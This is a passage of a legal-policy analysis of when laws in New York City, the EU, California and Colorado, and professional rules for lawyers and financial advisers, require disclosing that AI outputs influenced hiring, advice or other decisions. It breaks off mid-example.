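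Employers covered by the law must have an independent auditor test the software for racial and sex bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results. They must also notify candidates 10 business days before using the software, and say which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. Candidates can request another selection process, which the law firm DLA Piper describes as a right to opt out, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because the candidate has a disability.

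Unlike the other rules, New York's depends on how much weight the output carries, and an employer may still be covered even if its recruiter works carefully. The table shows which laws would probably apply if the employer used the same ranking in other ways, assuming the California employer is large enough to be covered.

| What the employer does | EU | UK | California | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
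| Rejects everyone below 150th without opening their CVs | Applies | Applies | Applies | Probably applies |
| Has a recruiter read each CV for 40 seconds | Probably applies if an outside firm supplies the ranking and recruiters nearly always follow it; otherwise unclear | Applies if the reading was a token gesture | Applies unless she meets all three conditions | Applies if the ranking counted most or overruled her |
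| Has a trained recruiter study each CV, and often interviews low-ranked applicants | Probably doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Applies if the ranking still counts most |

### How New York employers judged their own software

New York City has the longest record of how such a threshold works in hiring. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the bias audits and notices that the city's law requires. They searched in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

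These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer that published nothing may not have used any such software, or may have decided that its software didn't count. It may also have sent its notices only to applicants, and the students didn't apply. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or is exempt from it. If two employers used identical software, the law could cover only one of them, depending on how each described its hiring process.

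Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer in the study published a bias audit with a long disclaimer that its software was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt them from the law.

Lawyers and auditors provide stronger evidence that the threshold itself reduced compliance. Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* (September 2023) that several clients of one auditor had put their audits aside after the city adopted its final rule because they believed people were involved enough in their decisions. One lawyer said many companies argued that AI helped them handle more applications but did not outweigh other factors. He acknowledged that in many cases recruiters would not look at every one of the lowest-ranked applications. Another lawyer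 thought that if software leaves a recruiter with only 30 CVs to read, the employer has arguably relied solely on the software to reject everyone else.

Employers had other reasons to stay silent. The law doesn't prohibit biased software, but a published audit that reveals bias could help someone sue for discrimination. Some auditors told researchers that clients had paid for audits of software the law covered and then declined to publish them. A lower threshold would not have removed the incentive to withhold audits.

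Later evidence is still discouraging. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. But some of that software may only store applications, so the gap between these figures may overstate the number of missing audits.

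The city did little to check employers' judgements about their own software. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the DCWP.

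Better handling of complaints would help only partly, because the applicant ranked 180th is unlikely to complain about a missing notice if he doesn't know that the software exists. Reviewing published audits also can't reveal an employer that wrongly decided it was exempt and published nothing. The DCWP has agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their software where appropriate, which should tell it more about how they use rankings. It also has more money and staff, and its new commissioner has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). More employers may comply as a result.

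New York's experience shows that a city can't rely on employers to apply a threshold that depends on their internal processes unless they have to keep evidence of those processes. For example, a city could require an employer that claims an exemption to record how often its recruiters interview people whom the software ranked low. Nobody has been able to examine enough New York employers to know whether most of them misjudged the threshold.

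### Whether the threshold should be this high

New York's record may make the case for a high threshold look weaker than it is. If any use of software required a notice, nearly every large employer would have to send nearly every applicant much the same one. Applicants could not use these notices to choose between employers and would soon stop reading them. If notices went only to applicants whom no human had properly considered, those applicants would learn something unusual about their case.

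It would also suit the remedy these laws usually offer, which is a chance to have a human review the decision. Someone assessed only by software may gain a lot from that, while someone whose CV an experienced recruiter has already read carefully will probably gain less, even if a ranking influenced the recruiter.

Businesses add that a high threshold is clear and limits their costs. CalChamber (2025), California's chamber of commerce, argued that an early draft of the state's regulations would create unnecessary burdens and that the right to opt out should cover only significant decisions made without human involvement. The final definition of ADMT comes close to that limit, but CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, the state privacy agency's response to comments, records a complaint that even the revised version was too broad.

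The legal line is clear if nobody opens the CV, but much less clear if somebody does. An employer can't be sure how "meaningful", "analyse" and "more weight than any other criterion" apply to the recruiter's 40-second review. A rule that required only an opportunity for a human to intervene would be clearer, but almost any employer could satisfy it.

The main objection to these laws is that a deployer can avoid them with a review that changes nothing. A recruiter spending 40 seconds on each CV could get through all 200 in a little over two hours, which may well be cheaper than paying for an annual bias audit and sending notices. The recruiters whom Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed mostly felt in control of their decisions, so an employer that relies on such a review might not be acting cynically. Automation bias makes such a quick review less likely to catch the software's mistakes.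 The employment law firm Fisher Phillips describes proposed New York State laws that would close the loophole in New York City's law and let applicants sue both employers and the companies that develop and sell the software.

A regulator can check two of California's three conditions, whether an employer trained its recruiters and whether it gave them authority to depart from the ranking, because there should be documents to show it. The third, whether a recruiter analysed anything, is much harder to check. The test in *SCHUFA* avoids this difficulty because it depends on the overall pattern of decisions. A regulator could also test recruiters by placing a few strong CVs near the bottom of a ranking and seeing whether anyone noticed.

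Even a review that passed every test would not show that the software had no influence. A conscientious recruiter might spend ten minutes on the CV but read it knowing that he ranked 180th. She might notice a gap in his employment that she would have overlooked in someone ranked third. He would have had the human consideration that these laws are meant to protect, but he might still have missed out on the interview because of his ranking. The tests in Colorado's new law and the EU's AI Act are closer to this concern, because they depend on whether the output materially influenced the outcome.

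## Laws that ask whether the output materially influenced the outcome

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that make or use AI systems for listed high-risk purposes, such as filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and scoring people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". According to the Act's preamble, a system that does not materially influence the outcome is one that has no impact on the substance of a decision, and therefore none on its outcome, whether a person or software makes the decision.

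A system can qualify if its maker intends it to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories or finding duplicate applications;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a draft;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it (a school might check whether a teacher has graded some pupils unusually);
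- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing, searching or translating files.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption from high-risk status. Ranking job applicants counts as profiling, so the software that ranked the applicant 180th out of 200 would be high-risk even if every recruiter ignored its ranking.

This exemption is much easier to apply than a test of actual influence because it depends on what the maker built the system to do, and nobody has to work out how the system affected a particular decision. A maker that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before it puts the system on the market. But judging a system by its purpose can miss influence that doesn't come from a score. A search tool that misses some of an applicant's files may determine what the recruiter reads about him, although its maker could reasonably describe searching as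 preparation.

An employer that uses a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about people must tell those people that it does. The applicant would therefore be told about the software even if the recruiter read his CV carefully. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the system's output, so an employer could still argue that it doesn't apply because the recruiter relied on the CV.

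These duties were set to begin on August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses on the list, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. The right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so in practice it will probably be delayed too. Patients may gain little from either duty, because the Act covers most diagnostic software as a medical device and not through the list.

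### Colorado's two-part test

Colorado's law will apply almost a year earlier. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Polis signed on May 14, 2026, covers decisions made on or after January 1, 2027 about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the law applies to nonprofits and, unlike California's regulations, has no exemption for small businesses.

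Colorado's new act replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators dropped the earlier act's duty of reasonable care and its requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, and kept the focus on disclosure. They also changed the threshold. The 2024 act applied when AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision, which, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework to Replace*, only required the system to assist the decision and be capable of altering it.

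The new act defines ADMT more broadly than California's regulations do, as technology that processes personal data and produces output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. The deployer's duties apply only if the output materially influences the decision. This has two parts:

1. The output is a "non-de minimis factor" that is used in making the decision.
2. The output affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how the decision is made.

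Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

The second part is ambiguous. On a strict reading, the ranking affected the outcome only if the applicant would have got an interview without it. On a broader reading, using a ranking to choose among applicants is itself one of the listed ways of affecting the outcome. The word "outcome" supports the strict reading, while the phrase about how a decision is made supports the broader one.

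The strict reading would make the law very hard to enforce, because nobody can observe what the recruiter would have done with the same CV and no ranking. If, on the broader reading, every ranking that a recruiter uses affects the outcome, the second part adds hardly anything to the first.

Neither part mentions a human reviewer. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, contrasts this with California's test of human involvement. Under the wording of Colorado's act, a careful recruiter with full authority to ignore the ranking may still count as influenced by it.

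### Summaries, chatbots and other exclusions

Some of the act's exclusions are uncontroversial, such as calculators, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that a person analyses without machine learning. The act also excludes routine scheduling, advertising and fraud prevention. It excludes chatbots that give consumers information, provided that nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and that their usage policies forbid using them for such decisions. An employer that asked a chatbot to rank CVs could hardly rely on this exclusion, because it would intend the chatbot for a consequential decision.

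The exclusion for summaries is more doubtful. A tool is not ADMT if someone uses it solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for "human review of administrative processing". The act separately excludes summaries prepared for human review if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision.

An AI summary of a job interview that leaves out the candidate's best answer may lead a hiring manager to reject her, even if it contains no score or recommendation. The act would probably treat the software as a filing aid, so the employer would not have to notify her. Notice might be required if the summary described her as evasive, because the state's draft rules define an inference to include any opinion or characterisation. The requirement therefore depends on whether the tool expresses a judgement,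 although an omission can do as much damage.

### Why most patients will hear little

The act lists health care as a covered subject, but most of the act doesn't apply to organisations covered by HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law. These include most doctors, hospitals and health insurers. A healthcare provider gets this exemption only if it operates from a location in Colorado. Medical devices overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration are also exempt.

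Instead of the ordinary notices, these organisations must give patients a general notice that they use "advanced technologies", and may include it with other notices about patients' rights. In Colorado, Cohen's prostate patient might find this notice among the forms he signs on arrival, but it would not tell him that software had recommended his operation.

There are two exceptions. A hospital that uses AI to choose among job applicants has the same duties as other employers. A hospital that uses ADMT to decide whether a patient qualifies for financial assistance must describe the technology's role in plain language, either in a general disclosure beforehand or within 30 days of an adverse outcome. Patients could therefore be entitled to learn more about AI's role in a financial assistance decision than about its role in their surgery.

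One defence of the exemption is that a doctor advises and the patient decides, so informed-consent law is better suited to govern the doctor's use of AI. This doesn't explain why the exemption also covers health insurers. If an insurer's software leads it to refuse payment for an operation, the patient has nothing to consent to and is in much the same position as a rejected job applicant. The act deems other insurers compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to an existing Colorado law on insurers' use of algorithms.

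### What a rejected applicant would learn

An employer must give its first notice before it uses the software to influence a decision. In the notice, the employer states that it uses or will use covered software and explains how to learn more. A prominent link near the application form is enough. An employer that ranks applicants can't know at this stage whether the ranking will influence the decision about any particular person, so a cautious one will probably post the link for everyone.

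The second notice is more useful, and the threshold matters most here. An employer that rejects someone must send it within 30 days if the software materially influenced the decision. The notice must describe the decision and the software's role, and explain how the applicant can find out the software's name, version and developer, what kinds of personal data it used, and where the data came from.

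The applicant can then ask the employer to correct inaccurate data, but the employer need not correct a score or prediction. He can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. Colorado provides this review as a remedy after a decision has harmed someone, while California uses a similar test of human involvement to decide whether its regulations apply.

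The state's draft rules would require much more detail in the second notice. Under the August version, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, the notice must give specific reasons for the outcome, and saying that the applicant did not meet "internal standards" is not enough. The notice must also describe the role of any human reviewers. In one example, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that the software's score counted equally with the scores from the employees who interviewed her. If a score was among the main reasons for the decision, the notice must include it.

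An employer that can't explain how the software materially influenced its decision would be breaking these rules. The explanation is fairly easy to give when the employer combines scores using fixed weights. It is harder when a recruiter reads a CV after seeing the applicant's rank, because the employer would have to accurately describe an influence that the recruiter might sincerely deny.

Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, asks for still more detail in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on a later draft. Thornhill gives the example of an employer that says only that it considered "employment information", so the applicant can't tell what to challenge. If he learned that the employer had recorded four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve, he could check the record or dispute what the employer had counted as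 relevant. Thornhill also distinguishes the factors that produced the software's output from the employer's reasons for acting on it. A ranking might depend mostly on experience, for instance, while the recruiter acted on it because she had time for only 20 interviews.

The act's main weakness is enforcement. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so the applicant can't sue under the act. Before bringing a case, the attorney general must usually give an employer 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, legislators gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act, assuming the department would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

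### A trifling factor or an insubstantial one

The act doesn't define a de minimis factor, but it lets the attorney general make rules that clarify material influence. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, requested public comment on two possible standards. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis if it has only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact on the outcome. Under Standard 2, it is de minimis if it is not a substantial factor in the decision.

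Many AI outputs would fall between trifling and substantial. If a ranking accounted for a tenth of a decision and an interview for the rest, the ranking would be more than a trifle, but few people would call it substantial. The trifling-factor standard would cover it, but the substantial-factor standard probably wouldn't.

Both standards start from the same presumption. The rules would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if it limited the options, set a threshold, or produced a rank, score, recommendation or other inference, and if three things were true:

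- it concerned the person whom the decision was about;
- the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or it screened the information that reached her;
- the outcome was consistent with it.

The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence. What it needs to show depends on the standard.

| | Trifling-factor standard | Substantial-factor standard |
|---|---|---|
| If other factors mattered more | The output can still count | The output may not count if independent factors played a significantly larger role |
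| Evidence that helps the deployer | The decision-maker recorded her own judgement before the output was available to her, never saw it, decided against it, applied a documented and consistent cut-off, or otherwise judged independently | The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, the outcome was consistent with that information, and she had the authority and subject knowledge to decide |

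Under the trifling-factor standard, any one of these facts may be enough. The substantial-factor standard joins the items in its list with "and", which suggests a deployer should show every item, but an ordinary competent review would meet most of them.

The act's wording gives some support to both. "De minimis" normally means too small for the law to bother with, which is close to "trifling". However, the act already excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" in a separate sentence, which would add little if a de minimis factor were simply a trivial one. The substantial-factor standard also brings back a phrase that legislators had just removed. But they removed it partly to raise the threshold, and the proposed standard gives it a stricter meaning than the 2024 act did.

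### The applicant ranked 180th

Suppose the recruiter works in Colorado. She saw the applicant's rank, read his CV for 40 seconds and rejected him. The presumption applies under either standard because the ranking was about him, she saw it before deciding, and a rejection is consistent with coming 180th out of 200. Pepper (2026), in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, therefore advises employers to expect the act to cover any tool that ranks or scores people, whichever standard the state adopts.

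Under the trifling-factor standard, the employer would struggle to rebut the presumption, because the recruiter neither recorded a view before seeing the ranking nor decided against it. Showing that the CV mattered more would not help much, since a factor isn't trifling merely because others played a bigger role. Unless the applicant failed some fixed requirement, such as holding a driving licence, the employer would probably have to tell him about the ranking.

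The substantial-factor standard gives the employer a much better chance. The employer could argue that the recruiter had read the whole CV, understood the job and was free to invite the applicant. The attorney general could reply that a recruiter who already knew the applicant's rank and read for only 40 seconds did not review the CV independently. A court might accept either argument.

The employer would also have to show that the rejection was consistent with the CV, but this is easy in a competitive search. An employer that can interview only 20 of 200 applicants can find a reason to reject almost anyone. The requirement would be more useful for decisions with a clear standard, such as whether a tenant's income covers the rent.

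| What happened | Trifling-factor standard | Substantial-factor standard |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter never opened his CV because of his rank | Employer must tell him | Employer must tell him |
| She saw his rank, then read his CV for 40 seconds | Employer probably must tell him | Unclear |
| She saw his rank, then studied his CV for ten minutes | Employer probably must tell him | Employer probably need not tell him |
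| She recorded her rejection before the ranking was available | Employer need not tell him | Employer probably need not tell him |
| He lacked a licence that the employer demands of everyone | Employer need not tell him | Employer probably need not tell him |

The ten-minute review best shows how the two standards differ. Knowing the applicant's rank may affect how the recruiter reads his CV, even if she reads it carefully. Under the trifling-factor standard, this possible effect matters, and the easiest way for an employer to deal with it is to hide the ranking until she has recorded her own view. The substantial-factor standard depends mostly on whether she did her job properly. Its list of evidence closely resembles California's three conditions, so a law meant to depend on the output's influence would again depend largely on whether a human decided.

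Some businesses wanted this result. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, had complained that the act's threshold was significantly lower than California's. It asked the state to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the act when a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if someone refers to the output. Byte Back's lawyers expected the substantial-factor standard to make it easier for companies to fall outside the act.

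### Does agreeing with software show that it influenced you?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argued in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that the trifling-factor standard could cover virtually any output that a decision-maker reviews and agrees with, even though she might have reached the same conclusion from separate evidence. The Chamber added that correlation between an output and a decision "does not establish causation".

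The department issued an interim draft on October 6, 2026. Crenshaw (2026), writing the Chamber's response, says the draft adopted the substantial-factor standard. The draft kept the presumption but recognised more ways to rebut it, including fixed cut-offs that a deployer applies consistently and other evidence recorded at the time. Crenshaw welcomed these changes but still objected to presuming influence from a consistent outcome. The presumption would apply when a trained reviewer independently agrees with an accurate tool, so in the Chamber's view the rule "penalizes accuracy". It might also discourage companies from paying for human review if they would still be covered by the act.

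The Chamber is right that agreement is weak evidence of influence, and in hiring much of it can arise by chance. Suppose software ranks 200 applicants at random, and a recruiter picks 20 for interview without looking at the ranking. On average, 162 of the 180 people she rejects will also be outside the software's top 20, because nine-tenths of all applicants are. If she had glanced at the ranking before each decision but ignored it, the rules would presume that it had influenced about 90% of her rejections.

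A presumption determines who has to produce evidence when nobody knows whether the software caused the outcome. It isn't a finding that it did. The employer decides how recruiters use the ranking, and can keep a record of what they thought before they saw it. The applicant usually has no way of learning what happened. If he had to prove influence first, he would need the information in the notice to show that he was entitled to the notice, and the employer would seldom have to tell him anything.

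Deleting the condition that the outcome match the output would also broaden the presumption, because it would then apply to people the recruiter had invited despite a low rank. The Chamber instead proposes replacing that condition with the facts that now rebut the presumption, such as the reviewer's authority, knowledge of the subject and independent review. An employer with a competent reviewer would then fall outside the act by default and might never have to produce evidence that the ranking made little difference.

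A better presumption might depend on the overall pattern of decisions, like the test in *SCHUFA*, and apply only where recruiters almost never interview low-ranked applicants. An employer could rebut it by having recruiters judge a random sample of CVs without the ranking and showing that they still rejected mostly the same applicants.

SIFMA, which represents securities firms, wanted the state to strengthen the substantial-factor standard (2026). It also argued that software does not materially influence a decision when it only sorts cases for a person to review. This is reasonable if the person looks at every case afresh and the sorting affects only the order. It is less convincing if the software approves some loan applications immediately and sends the rest to an employee, who knows that each one has already failed to get automatic approval. The presumption would also apply where sorting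 determines what information reaches the decision-maker.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay filed joint comments on October 26, the day of the department's public hearing. The consumer groups considered the proposed rules on automated decisions a step forward overall, but identified provisions that deployers could use to escape their responsibilities. EPIC's Kara Williams told the hearing that "many of the draft rules will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility".

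That criticism of the rules in general applies well to the substantial-factor standard. An employer could add a box to its hiring software for recruiters to confirm that they independently reviewed the CV. Most would tick it honestly, because people tend to feel in control of decisions that software has shaped. The employer would then have written evidence of independence for every applicant, including those rejected because of the ranking. A recruiter's signed statement that she reviewed other information shows that she did some work, but it is poor evidence that the ranking made no difference.

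A record made before the recruiter sees the output would be harder to produce as a formality. The trifling-factor standard specifically mentioned such a record. In a comment, Thornhill asks for similar records, made at the time, that show what the human decision-maker actually considered. The act already requires deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years, but its examples are mostly about the software, such as version numbers and change logs.

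Even so, Colorado's presumption improves on New York City's hiring law, under which employers could decide privately that the law didn't cover their software and publish nothing. A Colorado employer that reaches the same conclusion about a ranking will need some evidence for it if the attorney general investigates. How much this matters will depend on how often the attorney general does so.

### Unfinished rules and a pending lawsuit

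Business groups used the October hearing mainly to ask for more time. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology companies, banks and others also worried about conflicts with existing laws. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the publication of the final rules and the date companies must start complying. According to Crenshaw, the department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. An employer that misjudged in good faith whether a ranking was a substantial factor would probably face little risk of enforcement at first.

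The attorney general does not appear to have issued final rules by early December 2026. The act requires him to adopt rules by January 1, 2027, on the notice after an adverse outcome and on people's rights to correction and review. Rules on the meaning of material influence are optional. If he left them out, employers would have to rely on the act's wording alone to decide when an output was a "non-de minimis factor" and therefore required the adverse-outcome notice.

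Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, and enforcement was suspended. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on October 8 that the lawsuit was continuing and enforcement was still suspended. Because legislators have replaced the act xAI challenged, it is unclear how much of the company's case still applies, or how long the suspension will protect employers once the new act takes effect.

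## What lawyers, consultants and financial advisers must tell clients

Lawyers and investment advisers act for their clients, and the law already requires them to keep those clients informed, even where no legislature has considered AI. An employer doesn't advise job applicants, so an applicant depends on statutes like Colorado's to learn that software ranked him.

Suppose a chef is suing the restaurant that dismissed him, and the restaurant offers $60,000 to settle. His lawyer gives the facts of the case to an AI system, which predicts that he has a 35% chance of winning at trial. She advises him to take the money and does not mention the system.

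### What an agent must tell her principal

In American law, an agent acts on a principal's behalf and subject to his control, as the chef's lawyer does when she negotiates with the restaurant. Section 8.11 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on certain facts that she knows or should know. As O'Hare (2019), in *Private Ordering and Improving Information Flow to the Board of Directors*, sets out, the duty covers a fact if either of these is true:

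- the agent realises, or has grounds to realise, that this principal would want to be told it;
- the fact is material to the agent's duties to the principal.

An agent can stay silent if telling the client would violate a superior duty to someone else, such as a lawyer's duty to keep another client's secrets.

The first condition depends on what this principal wants, however unusual. If the chef has told his lawyer that he distrusts software predictions, she has reason to know he would want to hear about this one. A patient with the same distrust has a weaker claim to be told, because section 8.11 covers facts of any kind, while even the subjective limb of the Australian and British test covers only the risks of treatment.

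If the chef has never mentioned AI, he has to rely more on the second condition. His lawyer has a duty to advise him on the offer, and she based her advice partly on the prediction, so he can reasonably argue that the prediction was material. She could answer, as Cohen does for doctors, that she also drew on past cases and conversations with colleagues, which nobody expects her to list. That answer is weaker if the 35% figure was her main reason for recommending the settlement.

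A principal can instruct his agent in advance about when to disclose AI use. He might ask his lawyer to tell him whenever she uses AI to assess his case, or say that he doesn't want to be told. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) includes a duty to comply with a principal's lawful instructions. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, adds that an agent must interpret an instruction according to what she reasonably believes the principal would want when she acts. A client who wrote "no ChatGPT" in 2023 would probably want the rule to cover a rival chatbot today, but probably not a spell-checker.

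General permission covers less when an agent has a conflict of interest, as when a financial adviser earns a commission from the company whose AI tool she uses. DeMott explains that a client's consent to otherwise disloyal conduct must concern a specific act, or a type of act the client could reasonably expect. The adviser must also disclose the material facts, unless the client has made clear that he already knows them or doesn't want to know them. A contract term permitting "technology" would hardly be enough.

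The duty to inform applies even when an agent has been loyal. O'Hare contrasts this with Delaware corporate law, where directors must volunteer information mainly when silence would be disloyal. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo!* (2016), a shareholder alleged that Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, had asked a committee to support a large pay package for a man she wanted to hire while withholding his name, position and qualifications. A Delaware judge cited section 8.11 and reasoned that officers, as agents, must give the board the information it needs to do its job. O'Hare doubts that other Delaware judges will quickly adopt this reasoning, partly because neither side had argued the point.

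Many people who give advice are not agents. In *Johnson v. Priceline.com*, travellers who bid for hotel rooms through Priceline complained that it had, without telling them, kept the difference between their bids and the lower price it paid. They called Priceline their agent, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim because they had not shown an agency relationship. A company that merely sells a client access to an investment program could similarly argue that it is not the client's agent. Lawyers have less room to argue this, and their profession has its own rules on what to tell clients.

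### When a lawyer must mention AI

The American Bar Association (ABA) applied its model rules of conduct to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion doesn't require lawyers to disclose every use. A lawyer has to raise the subject, or answer truthfully, in these situations:

1. The client asks how she did the work or whether she used generative AI, or his contract or written guidelines require her to tell him.
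2. She wants to enter information about his case into a tool that learns from what its users enter. She needs his informed consent first, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough.
3. Her use of the tool is relevant to the basis of her fee or to whether the fee is reasonable.
4. The tool's output "will influence a significant decision in the representation". The opinion's examples are evaluating how a lawsuit might turn out and selecting a jury.
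5. The client hired her for her particular skill and judgement, and using the tool without his knowledge would violate their agreement or his reasonable expectations.

The opinion treats this list as incomplete. In other cases, a lawyer has to consider how important the tool is to the task, how important the task is to the whole case, how the tool handles the client's information, and whether knowing about the tool would affect the client's confidence in her work. She will often conclude that she doesn't need to tell the client. For example, she doesn't need the client's consent to brainstorm with a chatbot if she enters nothing about the case.

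The chef's lawyer should have consulted him, because she used the system to predict how his lawsuit would turn out and the prediction influenced her advice on the offer. She may also have needed his consent before entering the facts. That duty protects his secrets and would apply even if she had ignored the prediction.

It is less clear how much influence the fourth situation requires. Read literally, it covers a lawyer who gives the prediction a little weight among other considerations. But the opinion explains that a client would reasonably want to know whether his lawyer is exercising independent judgement or deferring to the tool. A lawyer who reads the prediction, tests it against similar cases and moves her estimate from 45% to 42% has been influenced without deferring. The literal reading is safer for the client, since lawyers may not notice when they have begun to defer, but under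 it lawyers would also have to tell clients about more outputs that made almost no difference.

Either reading covers more cases than a test of changed outcomes would. The lawyer has to decide whether to consult the chef before anyone knows if he will accept the offer. She only has to know whether she is going to use the system's prediction, not what she would have advised without it.

The ABA's opinions are persuasive but do not bind state bars or courts, according to Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*. California has been trying to write a binding rule. In August 2025 the state's Supreme Court asked the State Bar, which regulates California's lawyers, to consider putting its existing advice on generative AI into the rules of professional conduct. The court also wanted the bar to consider agentic AI, meaning systems that can carry out tasks without a person prompting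 each step.

The first draft, described in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had a materiality threshold. It would have required lawyers to tell clients about any use of technology that poses a significant risk or "materially affects" the scope, cost or methods of the work, or how lawyer and client make decisions. Lawyers would have had to tell clients enough to make informed decisions about their cases.

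After public comments, the drafting committee removed that threshold. Under the June text in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), a lawyer's duty to keep a client informed includes "evaluation of the lawyer's communication obligations" about technology. The lawyer must consider how novel the technology is, its risks and benefits, the scope of the work and how sophisticated the client is. The State Bar had already published similar advice in 2023. The table compares how the ABA's opinion and the two drafts would probably apply to the chef's case.

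| What the lawyer uses AI for | ABA Opinion 512 | California, March 2026 draft | California, June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the grammar of a letter | No need to tell him | No need to tell him | Probably no need to tell him |
| Drafting a court document in two hours instead of ten | Must consult him if it bears on her fee | Must tell him if it materially affects the cost | Must consider whether to tell him |
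| Predicting the result of a trial before she advises on the offer | Must consult him | Must tell him if the prediction materially affects the decision | Must consider whether to tell him, and probably should |

The June draft is more flexible, but a lawyer could satisfy its wording by considering whether to tell the client and deciding not to. It would be hard to discipline her unless that decision was plainly unreasonable. The draft also lists novelty as a factor but doesn't directly mention how much a tool's output influences the advice. A familiar tool that determines the advice might therefore seem to call for less discussion than a new one that barely affects it, though a lawyer could still count heavy reliance as one of the risks.

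In *Supplemental Public Comment*, Morris (2026) supported applying lawyers' existing duties to AI but asked the committee to clarify the standard for communicating with clients. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists the amendments as open for another round of comments until January 12, 2027.

Both drafts treat confidentiality separately. Under the June version, a lawyer who enters a client's information into an AI system reveals it if this creates a substantial risk that the system or another user could access, keep or use it improperly. She would then normally need the client's informed consent, however little the output affected her advice.

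### What a reasonable investor would find important

Courts have defined materiality most carefully in disputes about investments. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a shareholder complained that two companies had left important facts out of the document asking shareholders to approve a takeover. A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The US Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because companies afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivial information. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important, meaning that disclosing it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

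The difference between "might" and "would" matters a good deal for AI, because almost any use of software might interest some client. Under *TSC*, a court would also have to consider what the client already knew. Someone who opens an account with an automated investment service knows that software chooses his funds, so a notice saying so adds nothing. The same notice could be very important to someone who pays extra for an adviser and believes she studies each investment herself. The reasonable-patient standard is also based on the recipient's view of the decision.

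*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) concerned uncertainty about a future merger. Basic, a manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was holding merger talks, although it was. Shareholders who sold before the merger became public missed the higher price. The company argued that talks were immaterial until the two sides had agreed on the price and structure of the deal. The Supreme Court disagreed and said the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A merger can matter so much to a small company that even early talks may be material.

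A small example shows how this might work for AI advice. An adviser uses an AI tool to recommend that a client move $200,000 of savings into a different fund. She knows two things about the tool that she hasn't told him:

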